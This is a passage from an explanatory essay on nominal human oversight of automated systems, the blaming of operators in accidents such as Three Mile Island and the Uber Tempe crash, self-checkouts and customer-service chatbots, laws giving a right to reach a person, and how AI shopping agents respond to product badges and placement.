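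Because Kern and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random, this is good evidence that a stated human role can make a process seem fairer. Lobel cites experiments in which patients were willing to give up better health care to have a human decide instead of AI. But other factors may matter more than the human role. In a 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite, people found legal decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved, but the source of the data affected perceived legitimacy far more.

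Other findings conflict. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of how pupils respond to decisions, cites research in which students lost confidence in their essay marks after learning that AI had assigned them, but also notes studies that reached the opposite conclusion about AI and fairness. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that they challenge simple accounts of algorithm aversion.

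People can see a process as fair and still want someone to test it. The second premise also requires people to examine a system less closely, or tolerate more faults in it, once they hear about the reviewer. Evidence for this is limited, and Green argues it mainly from cases. One is Austria's public employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers get. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limitations, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

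The Austrian case shows how an agency can use its reviewers to answer criticism. It does not show that the critics were satisfied, or that the service would have dropped the algorithm without reviewers. Researchers could test the effect of having reviewers more directly by showing officials the same flawed system, telling half of them that staff review its output, and comparing how much testing each group demands before approving it.

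### Safeguards that give way to a reviewer

The evidence is firmer that having a human reviewer can weaken other safeguards, because some laws relax them when a person is involved. A company normally needs clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that only advises a health professional can fall outside the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice, and the developer must not intend the professional to rely primarily on that advice.

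The exemption depends on the developer's intention, so a doctor who always follows the advice does not necessarily bring the software back under the FDA's control. Duke University's team worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch, its program for warning of life-threatening reactions to infection, qualified as decision support. This shows that developers know how much the exemption depends on the role they intend for the doctor, though it does not mean that Duke's doctors follow the warnings blindly.

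A human reviewer can also make an automated decision harder to challenge in court. Teachers in Houston won a case over an algorithm that rated their performance because they had no way to find out how it reached its scores. According to Crootof and colleagues, adding a person to such a process makes it harder to argue that the government failed to follow a proper procedure, so a teacher might have a weaker case even if the score were still unexplained.

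An agency's permission to use a system can depend on human involvement. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain circumstances, but only if people meaningfully review high-impact decisions. If the review is only nominal, the condition that made the system acceptable is not met, though the agency might still use the system.

In all these examples, the law gives organisations a reason to appoint a reviewer, but nobody has counted how often they appoint one who does nothing. The argument is strongest where having a reviewer removes a regulator's check, a right or a ban that would otherwise apply. In other cases, nominal oversight is closer to a waste of money.

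### What a formal reviewer is still good for

Even a nominal review can leave useful records. If a log shows that one official approved 400 claims in a day, an auditor has evidence that nobody examined them properly. But software could record most of its own decisions without a reviewer, and a signature, as in the Uber case, does not prove that anyone examined the evidence.

When the law sets a standard for review, someone harmed by a nominal review can also argue that the organisation broke the law. EU guidance against token review, for example, requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. Colorado's law on facial recognition similarly defines meaningful review as review by trained people who have the authority to alter the decision. The argument is much weaker where the law requires only that a person be involved.

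An employer can later strengthen a nominal reviewer's role by assigning fewer cases or providing better evidence. Xie and Cullen (2025) argue in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that oversight is a capacity that education and professional training can develop, though they offer a theory and no data. The longer an employer waits, the harder this becomes, because reviewers who only approve decisions gradually lose the skill to make them. If the employer abolishes the role, they could lose that skill sooner. After a class action over MIDAS, Michigan committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud. This will protect claimants only if that person has the time and evidence to reject false accusations.

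Nominal review can have these advantages without anyone presenting it as real protection. A benefits office could say in its letters that staff approve the program's decisions but do not re-examine each claim. Claimants would know to check the decision themselves, and the office would still have its records and its staff. But an office that could lawfully use the program only if staff really reviewed its decisions would have good reason not to say this.

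### Barring people from intervening

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports any proposed human review. Green does not want governments to replace weak human review with algorithms that run alone.

Lobel argues that where automation performs better than people, the law should sometimes require it and forbid human intervention. She says critics judge AI by its absolute failures and rarely ask how often people fail at the same task. She would compare people and AI on performance, access, explainability, how easily their failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability.

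Her main precedent comes from aviation. International rules let aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and they are on autopilot. This precedent is narrow because the rule stops pilots from hand-flying only for a single, well-defined task, and trained pilots remain in the cockpit. In 2023, Crootof and colleagues knew of no laws that ban people from algorithmic decisions. The nearest cases they found were mandatory sentencing laws and fixed tables of compensation for injuries at work, which limit discretion without removing the person.

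The pooled experiments on people and AI and the research on judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants give Lobel some support. But those findings concern only one part of oversight, correcting individual decisions. A law could bar officials from changing those decisions and still require them to explain refusals to claimants, and it could still let an engineer stop the whole system. Crootof and colleagues add that a human judge might be worth keeping for reasons of dignity and justification even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately.

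A ban on intervention also requires prior proof that the machine is better. Lobel's rule would not protect a program like MIDAS if officials knew how it performed. But the Michigan audit that found MIDAS's 93% error rate came after the program had begun taking people's wages.

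## How people are blamed for systems they do not control

A reviewer who approves whatever a program proposes may still have to answer for the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist M. C. Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator's reputation or job suffers, while people go on thinking the technology is sound.

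Designers decide long in advance what a system will do, what it will show its operator and when it will hand over control. Managers decide how many people watch it and how much training they get. When something goes wrong, those decisions are hard to trace, but anyone can see what the operator did in the last few minutes. Rules also often hold the operator responsible. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, even if the autopilot flies it most of the way. Elish argues that automation has spread control among many people without spreading responsibility in the same way.

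This can happen without anyone intending it. Elish doesn't oppose automation either, and notes that it has made air travel much safer.

### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started. But two days earlier, someone had left valves closed after a routine test, so the backup water could not get through. A relief valve then opened to release pressure, as designed, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out.

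According to Elish, nothing in the control room showed that the test had left valves closed, and no instrument directly measured the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. With alarms going off, they decided the system had too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

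Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found "systemic" problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

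The operators made the accident much worse, and the plant might have recovered on its own if they had left the pumps on. But they acted on a false picture of the reactor created by other people's design choices.

### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measured the airspeed of Air France Flight 447 from Brazil to France. Without that reading, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, but one of the two junior pilots at the controls raised it.

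The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10. A recorded voice announced the stall, among many other alarms. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer classed the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. One pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, and all 228 people on board died.

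French investigators cited the pilots' responses, but also the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN's account mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had also flown mainly highly automated aircraft, so they may have lacked the practice they needed.

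Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only one left to blame.

This case supports Elish less clearly than Three Mile Island does. The stall warning was correct when it first sounded, and Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information and time to recover. Their share of the blame depends on how reasonable it is to expect a crew to trust one correct alarm among several confusing ones.

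Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after hidden software acted on faulty readings from a single sensor and pushed the nose down. In the few months between the crashes, the pilots were blamed for the system's failure. Boeing pointed to an existing emergency procedure that the first crew could have followed, and some American commentators questioned the training of foreign pilots. After the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft and attention moved to its design. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised Boeing's technical assumptions, its concealment of information and the regulator's weak supervision.

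In other cases the machine gets the blame from the start. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, because of a software error that its operators could not see. Newspapers blamed the computer, in reports that appeared after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed after a sudden, highly publicised accident, when people look for a cause before investigators have found one. Elish chose these cases and headlines as illustrations, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

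### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash. It includes a table that combines the car's data with video of the operator.

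| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path | Still looking down |
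| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

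The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash. If hard braking could only make the crash less severe, the car slowed gradually and left any further action to the operator.

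Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in independent tests on a closed course, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

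Until the autumn before the crash, two people sat in each test car. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras faced the operators, but Uber seldom checked the recordings. It still found that 18 operators had broken its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

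Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Streaming service records show that a television programme played on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone and that the programme was playing on another phone on the passenger seat.

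The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The average takeover time in experiments, 2.7 seconds, falls within that range, so success was likely but not certain. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but by the NTSB's estimate Vasquez would not have needed to if she had been watching the road.

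### Who faced charges

Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) reviewed the case because the prosecutor's office in the county where the crash happened had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019 it found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

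The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, but a reader who sees only that the operator was the "probable cause" could easily conclude that it blamed the operator.

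Uber's changes after the crash suggest how much it had controlled. It put a second person back in each car, monitored operators' attention as they drove, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and the car avoided Herzberg.

### The verdict against Tesla

A Florida jury divided blame differently in another case where a driver looked away. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, through Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

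In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, responsible for the rest. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, about $243 million in all. It was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Business groups make the best opposing case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They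 also say that the three features were not standard at the time, and that braking for hazards beside the road could make a car stop for no reason and be hit from behind.

The objection about braking is serious. The argument that the other two features were unusual is weaker, because General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 that monitored the driver's gaze and restricted its automated steering to mapped motorways. It is still uncertain whether those features would have saved Benavides. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might have left the phone on the floor or reached for it anyway.

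A judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse it, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

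### Experiments on blame

The Florida jurors heard weeks of evidence and still assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as the manufacturer. Experiments that hold the facts constant give some idea of how people divide blame.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This supports Elish in cases like Tempe, where both failed. But it goes against the idea that people always blame the nearest human, since participants readily blamed the machine when only the machine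 had failed.

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people make allowances for how hard it is for a driver to take over from the automation. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent a crash, but still blamed the driver most. This is closer to what Elish describes, since knowing about the driver's limited control made little difference to whom they blamed.

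By contrast, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for comparable mistakes. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that people blamed automation and its creators more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed a human driver for an equivalent crash.

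The type of mistake may explain why the results differ. People seem to judge a machine harshly when it alone causes harm, but less harshly when they can also blame a careless human. A company that keeps a person in the car may therefore face less blame than one that removes the driver, even if the person adds little safety. All these studies used short descriptions of imaginary crashes, and participants did not have to agree on a verdict or hear from the victims.

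In a 2025 experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or cancer. When an AI system had detected the bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 56% when no AI was used. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was not clearly different from the share without AI. The results for cancer were similar. This gives radiologists who worry about lawsuits a reason to follow the AI whenever it flags something, even when the flag is probably wrong.

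### Reverse centaurs

The writer Cory Doctorow makes much the same complaint about office and professional work. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), he describes a "centaur" as a person who gets help from a machine, such as a writer using a spell-checker, and a "reverse centaur" as a person who assists the machine, working at its pace and making up for its limitations.

Doctorow imagines a hospital that dismisses nine of its ten radiologists and tells the last one to check an AI's diagnoses. The AI works far faster than a person and is usually right, so the radiologist can't stay vigilant. The radiologist must still sign every diagnosis, and if the AI misses a tumour, the hospital can blame the radiologist. Doctorow argues that taking the blame is the real purpose of the job. He calls this arrangement an "accountability sink", a term he borrows from the writer Dan Davies.

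Elish and Doctorow differ over motive. In Elish's account a moral crumple zone can form by accident, while the hospital in Doctorow's example creates one to save money. His example is a prediction about what employers will do, and showing that hospitals hire people to take the blame would require evidence from actual hospitals. If the AI and the radiologist together miss fewer tumours than ten radiologists used to, patients benefit from the arrangement even though it is unfair to the radiologist.

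### A fair share of blame

Some operators deserve blame. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, a driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, then crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver may have pressed the wrong pedal, but Autopilot was not in control, so there is little reason to call the driver a crumple zone.

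Whether blame is fair depends on what the person could have known and done, and on whether they broke a clear duty. The table applies these tests to the main cases and lists who else could have prevented the harm.

| Case | Could the operator have known? | Could the operator have acted in time? | Did the operator break a clear duty? | Who else could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Not easily; readings were missing or misleading | Yes, with the right information | Not clearly | Plant managers, control-room designers |
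| Air France 447 | Partly; the stall warning was correct but intermittent | Yes | They did not carry out the standard recovery | Airbus, those responsible for training |
| 737 MAX, first crash | They did not know the software existed | Possibly, by recognising the symptoms | Not clearly | Boeing, the regulator |
| Tempe | Yes, by watching the road | Probably | Yes | Uber, Arizona |
| Key Largo | Yes, by watching the road | Yes | Yes | Tesla, according to the jury |

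Safety specialists also use a "substitution test", in which they ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, replacing the operator will not prevent the next accident. In Tempe, 18 other breaches of the phone ban suggest that the job made operators more likely to look away. Because Uber mostly checked recordings after someone reported a problem, nobody can tell how common this was. But even if many operators looked away, Vasquez knew that she had to watch the road, and nothing prevented her from doing so.

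In ordinary moral judgement, Vasquez can be fully to blame for looking away and Uber can also be fully to blame for removing the safeguards that would have protected Herzberg from an inattentive operator, although a civil jury has to assign percentages of blame that add up to 100. Uber's engineers and managers knew, or should have known, that people are bad at monitoring. The concept of a moral crumple zone applies to Tempe mainly because the only person the criminal courts punished had the least power over how Uber ran its tests. That does not prove that prosecutors should have charged Uber, since poor safety management is not always a crime.

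### Making companies pay

Holding makers and employers liable gives the people who control the design a reason to improve it. A driver who pays damages can only drive more carefully, whereas a manufacturer can change every car it sells. The business groups that support Tesla reply that large awards act as an "innovation tax", because a company that adds one safety feature may then be sued for not adding others. Their argument is stronger for emergency braking, which reduces insurance claims, than for partial automation, which has shown little additional safety benefit.

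Liability also changes less when companies settle privately. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case over a driver who died when a car on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in California, as reported in IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The settlement terms are confidential, and without a trial, no jury decided how much the name had contributed to the crash.

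An operator can take the blame even when a company pays compensation. Uber compensated Herzberg's family, but Vasquez lost her job and has a criminal conviction. To protect operators, the law would have to limit their personal liability when they lack control. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for private motorists. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company is responsible instead. The immunity ends if the car signals the driver to take over and the time allowed runs out, so the protection depends on whether regulators require enough time for a driver who has not been watching the road.

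## How customers lose choice and a person to appeal to

Shoppers, like the drivers of test cars, can take the blame when a machine they did not design fails. A supermarket chooses its self-checkout scanners and decides how many staff stand nearby. If an item fails to scan, a customer who leaves with it may look like a thief. With automation, customers also do work that staff used to do, lose contact with employees who could bend a rule, and can let software choose products for them.

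### Work that moves to the customer

In *Shadow-Work*, Illich (1980) used the term "shadow work" for the unpaid work that an industrial economy needs alongside paid jobs, including most housework, commuting and shopping. The journalist Craig Lambert narrowed it in a 2015 book to "all the unpaid tasks we do on behalf of businesses and organizations", as quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Craig Lambert on shadow work*. His examples include pumping petrol, scanning groceries and assembling furniture. Online forms also fit this definition, because customers type in details that a clerk used to take down and have to find any typing mistakes themselves.

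At a self-checkout, the customer scans the goods, and the machine adds up the bill and takes the payment. The American supermarket chain Kroger introduced its first machines in Atlanta in 1986. According to The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, people welcomed them as a way to cut labour costs and shorten queues.

Customers are slower at checking out their shopping than cashiers are. Kwak (2020), in *Empirical Analysis on Comparison between Self-checkout and Regular Staffed-checkout lanes*, analysed 163,268 purchases at a large Polish supermarket. A purchase took about 23 seconds plus 2.2 seconds per item at a staffed till, and about 34 seconds plus 7.3 seconds per item at a self-checkout. The table applies these estimates to three baskets.

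| Items | Staffed till | Self-checkout | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 s | 56 s | 26 s |
| 10 | 45 s | 107 s | 62 s |
| 20 | 67 s | 180 s | 113 s |

The figures leave out queueing and bagging. A shopper with ten items therefore saves time at the machine only if its queue is at least a minute shorter, which it often may be. Shoppers seem to take this into account, since about half of those buying a single item used the machines, compared with fewer than a fifth of those buying more than 20.

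Some customers prefer the machine even when it is slower. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign studied an American grocery chain that introduced self-checkout between 2008 and 2011. Cashiers were about 100 seconds faster per transaction, and customers bought only 19% of items at the machines. But they bought 42% of condoms and 43% of pregnancy tests there, probably because no cashier would see the purchase. Sales of condoms and bowel treatments also rose after the machines arrived, so some people had apparently been going without them to avoid embarrassment. Customers preferred a cashier's help with fresh produce and bulky bags of dog food.

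Customers lose most when a shop closes all its staffed tills. A marketing expert quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-Checkout a Failed Experiment?* expects customers to leave shops that force them to use self-checkout, especially if prices do not fall. In a competitive market, some of the saving on wages should reach customers as lower prices or longer opening hours, but the checkout studies did not measure either.

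### Who takes the blame for a missed scan

Retailers pay for most mistakes at self-checkouts. A study of 39 retailers, led by Matt Hopkins at the University of Leicester, found that store losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after stores installed the machines. Customers failed to scan an item in between 1% and 4.8% of transactions. Each failure cost an average of €2.50, or roughly 2.5 to 12 cents when spread across all transactions. The industry has since got better at limiting losses, and the trade magazine Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher now than in 2018.

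Nobody knows how much of this is theft. Retailers' estimates range from 6% to 80% of losses. The Grocer reports that ECR Retail Loss, the industry group that commissioned the study, attributes most of the losses to ordinary people's everyday mistakes. After an on-screen prompt to check or rescan an item, more than 80% of customers corrected the error. This is consistent with honest mistakes, but a thief who thinks the machine has detected the theft also has good reason to rescan the item.

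When a cashier misses an item, the shop will usually treat it as a work error, but a customer who makes the same mistake can be accused of theft. Lesleigh Nurse said that a scanner froze while she was using a self-checkout at an American Walmart in 2016, and that workers stopped her at the exit and rejected her explanation. Police arrested her, and a court dismissed the case a year later. A law firm then sent her letters demanding $200, more than the groceries had cost. Fox Business' *Jury awards woman Walmart accused of shoplifting $2.1 million* reports that she sued and won.

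In a more recent dispute, Ford dismissed Kurt Kromm, an electrician who had worked at one of its Kentucky factories for 11 years, for allegedly not paying for a $1.95 cookie from a self-service pantry. According to Howard's *Alleged cookie thief sues Ford, Aramark for defamation* (2026), the accusation came from an automated payment machine's alert, but bank records showed that his payment had cleared. Ford offered him his job back with full back pay. He refused, and in November 2026 he sued Ford and Aramark, the catering company that ran the pantry. He alleges that Ford never checked the payment records before dismissing him, according to Bureau of AI's *Ford and Aramark sued by ex-worker* (2026), but no court has tested that claim yet.

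Both people eventually cleared their names, but only after an arrest in one case and a dismissal in the other. These are extreme cases. The retailers' figures count missed items, so they don't measure how often shops wrongly accuse customers.

Staff also have to deal with the machines' errors. The Shift Project describes workers who clear constant false alarms and calm angry customers, sometimes with fewer colleagues than before. If a shop removes too many staff, its customers have to do extra work and wait when they need help.

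### When nobody can make an exception

Suppose a customer misses a payment because she is in hospital, and her phone company charges a late fee. An employee who takes her call can cancel the fee or ask a supervisor who can. Like the software that manages workers, a chatbot can take her reason into account only if its designers allowed for it, and it can cancel the fee only if the company lets it. Otherwise it may repeat the rule or send her back to the menu.

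The loss therefore depends on what the company allows, and replacing the chatbot with a person does not always fix it. Call-centre staff who must follow a script have no more discretion than the clerk at the motor vehicle office. A company could also let its chatbot cancel small fees overnight, when no employee is on duty, which would help some customers, particularly those who are bad at arguing with staff.

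Chatbots are useful for routine questions, as IKEA found before it moved call-centre staff into other work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says they can handle large numbers of simple inquiries quickly, cheaply and at any hour. It also describes "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies, which is most harmful when a customer has an urgent problem such as a disputed payment. In Elliott Advocacy's *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, Amy Pollick describes asking PayPal for help after hackers emptied her account. PayPal's chatbot offered four times to connect her to a person, and she accepted each time, but it never connected her.

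### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company can also refuse to honour its chatbot's answers to a customer. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. According to the airline's chatbot, travellers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The same message linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first booking, but Air Canada refused.

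Moffatt reached human staff, but nobody who handled the request was both willing and able to correct the chatbot's mistake. After months of emails, an employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline still did not refund the difference, though it says it offered a C$200 coupon.

Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

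The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Fifteen months after the flights, the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision holds a company that chooses to use a chatbot responsible for the chatbot's false statements. But a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and many people would not pursue C$650 as far as Moffatt did. Moffatt also won because the chatbot's information was wrong. A customer who is correctly told about a harsh rule has no such claim, even if they deserve an exception.

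### Laws that give a right to reach a person

California has passed two laws on reaching human staff. The first, AB 578, has applied to food delivery companies since January 2026. If automation cannot solve a customer's problem, the company must promptly connect the customer to a person, according to Customer Experience Dive. Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* adds that refunds must go back to the original method of payment, so companies can't insist on giving app credit instead.

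The second, AB 1609, covers many more industries. Governor Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) explains that it applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use customer service chatbots. When a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a callback within one business day. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that the company must also disclose whether a customer service representative is a chatbot.

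Reaching a person quickly helps only if that person can resolve the problem. While legislators were debating the bill, a coalition of business groups led by CalChamber (2026) asked them to clarify whether any live representative would meet the 15-minute requirement or only one "capable of resolving the issue". If any representative will do, a company could comply by connecting a customer like Moffatt to someone who can apologize but can't issue a refund.

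The law may also protect jobs. *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026) discloses that a union, the Communications Workers of America, sponsored it. Customers and call-centre workers both gain if companies hire enough staff with the authority to solve problems, but workers gain more than customers if companies hire only to meet the deadline.

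European consumers have no general right to demand a person instead of a chatbot, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. But EU law requires businesses that use a chatbot to offer other means of contact as well, such as a phone number. The European Commission has considered a Digital Fairness Act, which could add a right to human contact.

### How an AI agent shops

With self-checkout and chatbots, customers still choose what to buy. An AI shopping agent can take over that choice too. Suppose someone asks an agent for a comfortable office chair for under £200. The purchase might go like this:

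1. The agent turns the request into search terms. "Comfortable" might become "highly rated", although the buyer has a bad back and needs firm support.
2. It searches one or more shops. The best chair may be in a shop that it cannot search.
3. It reads the results. The shop decides their order and which products carry a badge such as "Overall Pick".
4. It compares the products and may ask sellers for offers. It might accept the first reasonable one.
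5. It either asks for approval or pays. A buyer who sees only the winning chair can reject it but can't tell what the agent passed over.

People also discover what they want while they shop. A buyer who browses might notice an adjustable headrest and realise that it matters more than the price. Someone who delegates the search may never find this out.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured what influences an agent at the third and fourth steps, using nearly 4,000 sets of products for most versions of the test. The table converts the paper's September 2025 estimates into changes in the odds that the agent chose a product. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled, and 0.5 means they halved.

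| Change to the product | No special instruction | Told to ignore position | Also told to prioritise price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears in the top row | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Has an "Overall Pick" badge | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Has a "sponsored" tag | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Costs 10% more | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

These estimates imply that the badge would raise one product's chance of selection among eight otherwise identical products from 12.5% to about 56%. The agent was less likely to choose products that sellers had paid to promote, as a sceptical shopper might be, but it strongly favoured products the shop itself endorsed. Telling it to ignore position reduced the top row's advantage but did not eliminate it.

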